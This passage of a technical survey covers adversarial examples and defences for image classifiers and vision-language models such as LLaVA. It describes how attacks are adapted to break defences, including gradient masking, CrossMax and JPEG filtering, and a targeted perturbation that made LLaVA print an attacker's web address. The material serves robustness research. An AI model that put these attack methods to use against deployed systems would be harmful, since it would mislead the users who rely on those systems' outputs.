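Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition is a major cause of adversarial examples and may be the primary one. They studied small networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then try to reconstruct them. These networks represent more features when each feature is active less often, so the researchers could control superposition by changing how often features were active.

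They trained 30 networks, varying how often features were active, from always to a tenth of the time. Vulnerability generally rose with the number of features per dimension, but it dipped where networks arranged features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. This is another sign that vulnerability depends on how features are arranged as well as how many there are per dimension.

In the reverse experiment, adversarial training made the networks more robust and reduced the number of features they stored per dimension. In the networks compared in detail, features overlapped about twice as much on average without adversarial training. But the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their remaining superposition would predict, so reducing superposition was not the only way the training helped.

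Nobody can yet measure superposition directly in a full-sized network, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders to study it in ResNet18, an ImageNet classifier. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of features and reconstructs each internal vector from a few of them. The reconstructions were more accurate for networks with more adversarial training. The researchers take this as a sign of less superposition and could think of no other cause. Another possible cause is that robust networks respond to less of the fine detail in an image, which would leave fewer features to reconstruct whether or not they overlap.

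Attacks also activated more of the dictionary's features. In ResNet18's last stage, an ordinary image activated about 126 features, while an image altered by projected gradient descent activated about 351. We would expect this increase if attacks push on many overlapping features at once. But an autoencoder trained on ordinary images might need many features to describe any unusual vector, so a comparison with images that are unusual but not adversarial would strengthen the evidence.

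### Two explanations of transfer

Ilyas and colleagues argue that perturbations transfer because different networks learn the same non-robust features from similar data. They trained five network designs on the images with shifted labels. The original perturbations most often misled the designs that learned most from those images. Nakkiran's results fit this trend, since his perturbations did not transfer and networks learned nothing useful from them.

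Stevinson and colleagues instead attribute transfer to similar overlaps between features. They trained small networks from different random starting points and varied how often the inputs for different classes were active together:

| Pattern in the training data | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|
| Inputs independent | 5% |
| Classes active in pairs | 33% |
| Neighbouring classes active together, all the way round a circle | 98% |

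Networks tend to arrange features that often occur together so that they interfere less. When these co-occurrence patterns are stronger, fewer arrangements work well, and separately trained networks become more alike. Rotating a whole arrangement preserves the overlaps between features, so it does not affect an attack on the input, as in Gupta and colleagues' example of two rotated models.

Both explanations predict that networks trained alike on the same photographs will share weaknesses, and both fit the finding that O-Attack's surrogates arrange pictures much as other encoders do. Their predictions differ for networks that use the same patterns but store them differently, such as the small networks with independent inputs. Those networks all solved the same task from the same evidence, yet only 5% of attacks transferred. This result favours the overlap explanation, but only for a task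 with no weak, hidden patterns of the kind Ilyas and colleagues found in photographs.

A comparable test on photographs would train several networks on the same images while forcing their features into different arrangements. Stevinson and colleagues found a possible starting point when they fine-tuned a classifier pretrained on millions of ImageNet photographs and saw the order of the class directions vary at random between runs. They did not report whether attacks transferred between those runs. If attacks did transfer between separately pretrained networks whose class directions varied in this way, similar overlaps in the final layer could not be the reason.

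Another test would repeat the shifted-label experiment in the small artificial networks. Gorton and Lewis suggest that a network can learn from perturbations because they activate interfering combinations of features that are useful in themselves. In the worked example, though, a second network would partly learn to treat evidence of a horse as evidence of a cat, which is wrong. In the proposed test, the second network's accuracy on unaltered inputs would show whether superposition alone can produce perturbations from which a network learns something true.

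The explanations can also be combined, with the data determining which weak patterns are worth learning and superposition determining which of them an attacker can use to change an unrelated answer. Stevinson and colleagues argue along these lines that the same feature can be robust in one network and brittle in another, depending on how it overlaps with the directions that determine the answer.

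### Many inputs and fewer internal dimensions

In a larger image, a weaker pattern can still help a network classify the image. In the invented example, a pattern of 2/255 in each of 3,072 values gave 98.5% accuracy. With 150,528 values, a pattern of about 0.29/255 would give the same accuracy, because averaging over 49 times as many values reduces the noise sevenfold. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph vary together, so averaging reduces the noise less in real images. But a network trained on large images can still use patterns so weak that an attacker can reverse them with very small changes.

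The network has to fit what it learns into far fewer dimensions than the image has. ResNet-18 takes in 150,528 values and computes its scores for 1,000 ImageNet classes from an internal vector of 512 numbers, so the class directions cannot all be at right angles to one another. Superposition depends on this shortage of internal dimensions and does not require a large input, as in one of the artificial networks, which had only seven input values and two internal dimensions.

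With so few inputs, however, the attacks were not small for images. A perturbation of length 0.2, the size used to test the formula, changes each value by about 19 steps out of 255 when spread evenly over seven inputs. Overlap explains how evidence for a horse can produce the answer "cat", but producing that evidence with invisible changes still takes many pixels whose effects add up, as in the linear argument. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues varied the size of the image, and Stevinson and colleagues varied the width of an internal layer. An experiment that varied both would show whether more internal dimensions can offset the added vulnerability of a larger image.

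## How far training and filtering reduce the vulnerability

Developers can make a model harder to mislead by training it on perturbed images, or by cleaning each image before the model processes it. Many such defences have looked strong only because researchers tested them with attacks that weren't designed to defeat them. A defence's test score is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless the attacker knew how the defence worked and adapted the attack to it.

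### Training on the worst perturbation

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the loss low on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss low even after an attacker has changed every image for the worse:

$$\min_\theta \ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x_i + \delta_i, y_i)$$

Mądry and colleagues formulated the problem this way in 2017. The training program approximates the inner maximum with a few steps of projected gradient descent, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. It has to compute new perturbations for every batch because the old ones were computed for earlier weights. With 10 attack steps, each adjustment takes 11 forward and backward passes, compared with one in ordinary training. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) notes that this extra computation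 makes the method hard to scale up.

Adversarial training tends to lower accuracy on unaltered images because the network learns to ignore non-robust features that would have helped classify them.

### The best scores on RobustBench

RobustBench ranks CIFAR-10 classifiers by their accuracy under attacks of up to 8/255. These are some of its entries as of April 2026. The two numbers in each network's name give its depth and relative width:

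| Network | Synthetic images added to training | Accuracy, unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, ordinary training | none | 94.8% | 0% |
| WideResNet-34-10, Mądry and colleagues | none | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| WideResNet-28-10, 2023 | 20 million | 92.4% | 67.3% |
| WideResNet-70-16, 2023 | 50 million | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| WideResNet-94-16, 2024 | 300 million | 93.7% | 73.7% |

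The last row shows the highest score on the list. With enough extra images, the loss of ordinary accuracy nearly disappears. But further progress now takes far more data and computation. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and going from 20 million synthetic images to 300 million, along with a much larger network, added 6.4 points.

For ImageNet, the usual budget is 4/255. *RobustBench*, a guide by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues to the models their project offers for download, lists a best robust accuracy of 59.7% as of May 2026, with 78.6% on unaltered photographs. The full leaderboard has a few more models, so it may include higher scores. Adversarial training reduces accuracy on unaltered photographs more here. A ResNet-50 with ordinary training gets 76.5% of unaltered photographs right and none under attack, while one with adversarial training gets 64.0% and 35.0%.

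Most of these figures come from AutoAttack, which uses the networks' own weights. An adversarially trained network has no filter or random step to work around, so an ordinary full-access attack already targets the defence. To keep this true of the networks it lists, RobustBench excludes defences that use randomness, run an optimisation for each image, or have gradients that are generally zero. It also accepts results from stronger attacks. One network with an unusual internal block was 71.3% accurate under AutoAttack, but only 64.2% when researchers also tested it with perturbations computed on the network it was built from.

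Adversarial training makes classifiers more robust to computed perturbations, but it can make them less accurate under other kinds of image change. In a test by Croce and colleagues with heavy simulated fog, an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier was 74.4% accurate, while three adversarially trained ones were 22% to 39% accurate. Adversarial training still helps on average across all the kinds of image damage in that test set.

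### Making the vision encoder robust

A vision-language model can benefit from adversarial training without going through it as a whole, because a developer can train the encoder alone and put it back. TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this for CLIP. It uses ImageNet's labels, writing a caption such as "A photo of a dog" for each class. If φ(*z*) is the encoder's vector for a perturbed image *z*, and $s_k$ is the cosine of the angle between φ(*z*) and the vector for caption *k*, the loss for an image of class *y* is

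$$\max_{\|z - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ -\log \frac{e^{s_y}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) identify two problems with this training method. The loss uses only ImageNet's class names, so training can distort the vectors of images that show anything else. The loss also ignores a vector's length, because it uses the cosine, which depends only on direction. The language model receives the whole vector, including its length, and was trained on the original vectors, so it may misinterpret the new ones even when the image is unaltered.

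Their own method, FARE, uses no labels or captions. It keeps a copy of the original encoder, $\phi_{\text{orig}}$, and trains the new one to give every perturbed image nearly the same vector that the original gave the clean image:

$$\max_{\|z - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ \|\phi(z) - \phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\|_2^2$$

A low loss means the encoder is both stable and compatible, because the clean image is itself one of the possible values of *z*. Schlarmann and colleagues also prove that a low loss preserves the match between image and caption. If training moves an image's vector by 5% of its length, its cosine similarity with any caption's vector changes by at most 0.1.

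The training made two passes through ImageNet with 10 attack steps per image, which cost about 0.2% as much as training CLIP in the first place. The team then put the encoders into LLaVA-1.5, a model with 7 billion parameters, and changed nothing else in it. Captions are scored by CIDEr and answers by accuracy:

| Encoder | COCO captions: clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | VQAv2 answers: clean | 2/255 | 4/255 |
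|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 74.5% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 98.4 | 44.2 | 30.3 | 66.9% | 33.8% | 21.8% |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 109.9 | 53.6 | 31.0 | 71.7% | 34.9% | 23.0% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 88.3 | 50.9 | 35.3 | 63.2% | 41.0% | 31.7% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 102.4 | 57.1 | 40.9 | 68.3% | 40.7% | 30.5% |

The attacker again had full access, and the attack was strong enough to ruin the original model's answers. FARE's main advantage over TeCoA is that it lowers performance on unaltered images less. The two perform about equally on questions about attacked images.

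Targeted attacks lost more of their effectiveness. In one example at 4/255, LLaVA with the original encoder responded to a photograph of a street by printing a web address chosen by the attacker. With the FARE encoder trained at 4/255, it described "a busy street with many people and cars". A failed search cannot establish Schlarmann and colleagues' claim that such attacks are no longer possible with their encoder, and longer searches had made targeted attacks on OpenFlamingo more successful.

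*Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) argues that FARE lost useful guidance when it stopped using text, and introduces QT-AFT, which guides the training with higher-quality text than TeCoA's class names. A larger language model should not make any of these methods harder to use, because the computation needed for training depends on the encoder and the image size. A developer could protect several models that share an encoder by training that encoder once, provided each language model still processes the new vectors correctly. Higher resolution is a bigger problem, because every attack step during training has to process all the pixels.

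### Compression, denoising and purification

A filter changes only the image, so anyone can add one to a model they did not train. *A Survey of Recent Advances in Adversarial Attack and Defense* (2025) calls these methods purification.

JPEG compression represents each block of 8 by 8 pixels as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, then rounds the amount of each pattern, rounding the finest ones most heavily. This removes most of a perturbation made of weak, fine patterns. A denoising network is trained on pairs of noisy and clean pictures to predict the clean one, and it removes whatever looks like noise.

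Diffusion purification filters an image with a generator trained to turn random noise into pictures by removing the noise a little at a time. The filter first adds enough random noise to the image to mask the perturbation. For instance, noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 is about eight times as large as a perturbation of 8/255. The generator then removes the noise and fills in plausible detail. More noise destroys more of the perturbation but also more of the picture, and the generator may invent details to replace what was lost.

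These filters work best on perturbations that resemble noise. The strongest transfer attacks add faint outlines of the target scene, which a filter may keep as part of the picture.

Xu, Luo and Liu (2026), in *PDA*, attacked LLaVA-1.5 with a perturbation size of 2/255 and found that JPEG compression raised its accuracy under attack on VQAv2 questions from 45% to 68%. They do not describe adapting the attack to JPEG, so the result shows only that compression removes part of a perturbation that was not designed to survive it. An attacker who expects JPEG can find a perturbation that survives by replacing the rounding step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Athalye and colleagues used the same approach against thermometer encoding.

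Using several filters at once has not solved the problem. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) tested an ensemble of classifiers that each receive a differently transformed image, and concluded that it could not provide the expected robustness against attacks adapted to it. Tests of a filter can also be misleading when the filter contains no rounding. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024), a small convolutional network placed in front of a classifier strongly masked the gradients, although every step in the network had a derivative.

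### The fall of "Ensemble everything everywhere"

In 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence for classifiers that seemed to avoid the usual faults. Their defence, "Ensemble everything everywhere", shrinks the image to several resolutions, adds noise to each version, enlarges them again and feeds the stack to one network. Simple classifiers attached to several of the network's layers each score every label, and a rule called CrossMax combines the scores so that one layer's very high score can't determine the answer by itself. CrossMax subtracts each layer's highest score from that layer's scores, then each label's highest score from that label's scores, and finally takes the third-highest of the resulting scores for each label.

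There were good reasons to take the defense seriously. It resisted AutoAttack at 8/255 without any adversarial training and needed only one run of the network per image. Its gradients also seemed meaningful. When the designers started from a blank image and followed the gradient towards "cat", features of a cat appeared, which usually happens only with robust networks.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that the defence masked its gradients. The random noise made the loss jump about from one run to the next. CrossMax made the search harder still, since its output depends on a few scores at a time and the relevant ones change whenever the ranking changes. The team adapted the attack in stages, and tested each stage on 100 images:

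| Attack at 8/255 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Perturbation computed on a copy that averages the layers' scores instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradient also averaged over many random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more draws and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

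The biggest single drop on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax, a change that an attacker would think of only after learning how the defence combines its scores. None of the techniques was new. Zhang and colleagues conclude that researchers can now break most defences by applying known methods thoroughly, and that meaningful gradients do not prove that a defence is robust.

Fort found a bug in the first version of the attack that let the perturbations grow to ten times the permitted size, which made the defence look even weaker than it was. Under the corrected attack, the defence is still slightly more accurate than an ordinary network, which AutoAttack reduces to 0% accuracy.

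In Zhang and colleagues' account, three approaches have held up against adapted attacks: adversarial training, mathematical proofs about a particular network, and randomized smoothing.

### What randomized smoothing can certify

Randomized smoothing also adds noise, but it comes with a proof. The program makes many copies of the image, say 1,000, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. The network has usually been trained on noisy images so that it can recognise them.

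Suppose the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ in every pixel value, and a noisy copy gets the winning label with probability *p*. Then no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can make another label win, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and a perturbation moves the whole cloud. In the worst case, a flat boundary at distance *R* separates the winning label from the rest, and the perturbation heads straight for it. Moving the cloud by *r* lowers the winning label's share from Φ(*R*/σ) to Φ((*R* − *r*)/σ), which stays above one half until *r* reaches *R*.

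This guarantee holds whatever the attacker knows. Its only uncertainty is statistical, because the program has to estimate *p* from a sample. If all 1,000 copies get the same label, we can be 99.9% confident that *p* is at least 0.993, which gives *R* = 2.46σ. If all of 100,000 copies did, *R* would rise only to about 3.8σ.

The guarantee weakens as dimension grows if the budget limits the change to each pixel value. A perturbation that changes all *d* values by ε has length ε√*d*, so a radius of *R* covers every perturbation with ε up to *R*/√*d*. With σ = 0.5 and the same answer on all 1,000 copies, *R* is 1.23. That covers changes of up to 5.7/255 per value in an image of 32 by 32 pixels, but only 0.8/255 at 224 by 224. To cover 8/255 at the larger size, σ would have to be about 5, which is five times the difference between black and white.

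However, a larger image can tolerate more noise. If a 32-pixel image is enlarged to 224 pixels by copying each pixel into a 7-by-7 block, a classifier can reduce the noise sevenfold by averaging over each block. It can then withstand seven times as much noise, and √*d* is also seven times as large, so the guarantee per pixel does not shrink. Real photographs lie somewhere between the two cases. The noise hides their fine detail, but a classifier can still recover large shapes. The number of pixels therefore limits smoothing mainly when the answer depends on detail that heavy noise would hide.

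Voting is also slow with a vision-language model. In timings by Xu and colleagues, the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA took 4.5 seconds per answer on one graphics card, so a thousand answers generated one after another would take 75 minutes. The vote needs a short list of possible answers, too, because freely written descriptions will rarely match word for word.

### Asking the question in several ways

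PDA, a framework by Xu and colleagues, varies the question and leaves the image unchanged. A language model without access to the image rewrites the user's question in five ways and breaks each version into three simple questions, such as what the main object is or which part of the body a garment covers. The vision-language model answers all 15 questions, the language model combines each group of three answers into one, and a vote among the five results decides the final answer. The idea is that an attacker computes a perturbation for one question, so it may not work when the question is reworded.

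The team compared PDA with the two robust encoders on LLaVA-1.5, using projected gradient descent at 2/255. ImageNet-D is a set of generated pictures that show familiar objects with unusual backgrounds and textures:

| Defence | VQAv2: clean | VQAv2: attacked | ImageNet-D: clean | ImageNet-D: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 44.5% | 62.5% | 24.8% |
| TeCoA | 78.7% | 68.9% | 61.3% | 56.9% |
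| FARE | 82.8% | 70.3% | 64.0% | 51.1% |
| PDA | 87.1% | 75.4% | 75.8% | 57.0% |

Xu and colleagues also adapted the attack to PDA by averaging the loss over different rewordings, different sets of simple questions, or both. Accuracy stayed at or above 70% on VQAv2 and 53% on ImageNet-D. The test looks fair because the attacker knew the defence.

The attack was weak, though. It left the undefended model 44.5% accurate on VQAv2, whereas the attack by Schlarmann and colleagues left the same model 2.9% accurate at the same budget. With FARE, the model was 70.3% accurate under the first attack and 34.9% under the second. The two teams used different samples of questions, but the undefended model's accuracy on clean images differed by only 12 points. Quadrupling the budget to 8/255 lowered the undefended model's accuracy by only another 6 points, and the attack that averaged over both kinds of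 rewriting reduced accuracy on VQAv2 less than either of the simpler attacks did. These results suggest that the search stopped well short of the worst perturbation. Until someone repeats the test with a stronger attack, PDA's scores are best read as a rough upper limit on its accuracy under attack.

An attacker could also attack only the encoder, as Zini and colleagues did, so that the answers to all 15 questions describe the wrong scene. None of the adapted attacks on PDA tried this.

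On adversarial images computed using LLaVA, the PDA defense raised GPT-5's accuracy on ImageNet-D from 67% to 76%, with similar gains for Claude and Gemini. But PDA also raised LLaVA's accuracy on unaltered ImageNet-D images by 13 points, so the commercial models may have improved because simpler questions are easier to answer. Testing those models on unaltered images would settle this. The full version of PDA took 15.5 seconds per image, compared with 4.5 for the undefended model and 5.5 for a version that only rewords the question and counts votes.

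### Different robustness at the same dimension

Every CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, yet robust accuracy on these images at a budget of 8/255 ranges from 0% after ordinary training to 73.7% after the best adversarial training. High input dimension therefore does not by itself determine how vulnerable a classifier is. RobustBench also includes a small network that is proven to classify at least 32.2% of test images correctly under any attack within that budget. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.6%, so a stronger attack could lower it by at most about 0.4 percentage points. This guarantee comes with a large loss of ordinary accuracy, since the network classifies only 44.7% of unaltered images correctly.

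Results are similar for photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) reports 50.2% robust accuracy at 4/255 for a network with 28.6 million parameters, after changes to its first layers and the training procedure. The ResNet-50 with 35.0% robust accuracy is only slightly smaller and takes images of the same size.

These results don't show that the remaining vulnerability will disappear. The best CIFAR-10 network still loses 20 points of accuracy under attack, and the best ImageNet network on RobustBench's download list loses 19 at half the budget. Dimension may account for part of these losses, since Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that even defended models failed at smaller changes per pixel as resolution rose. Comparing the two networks can't isolate the effect of dimension, because the tests also differ in budget, number of labels and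 amount of training data. Such differences can matter a great deal even when image size stays the same. CIFAR-100 images are the same size as those in CIFAR-10, but they are divided into 100 classes, with a tenth as many training images per class. At the same budget of 8/255, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 is 42.7%, 31 points lower than on CIFAR-10.
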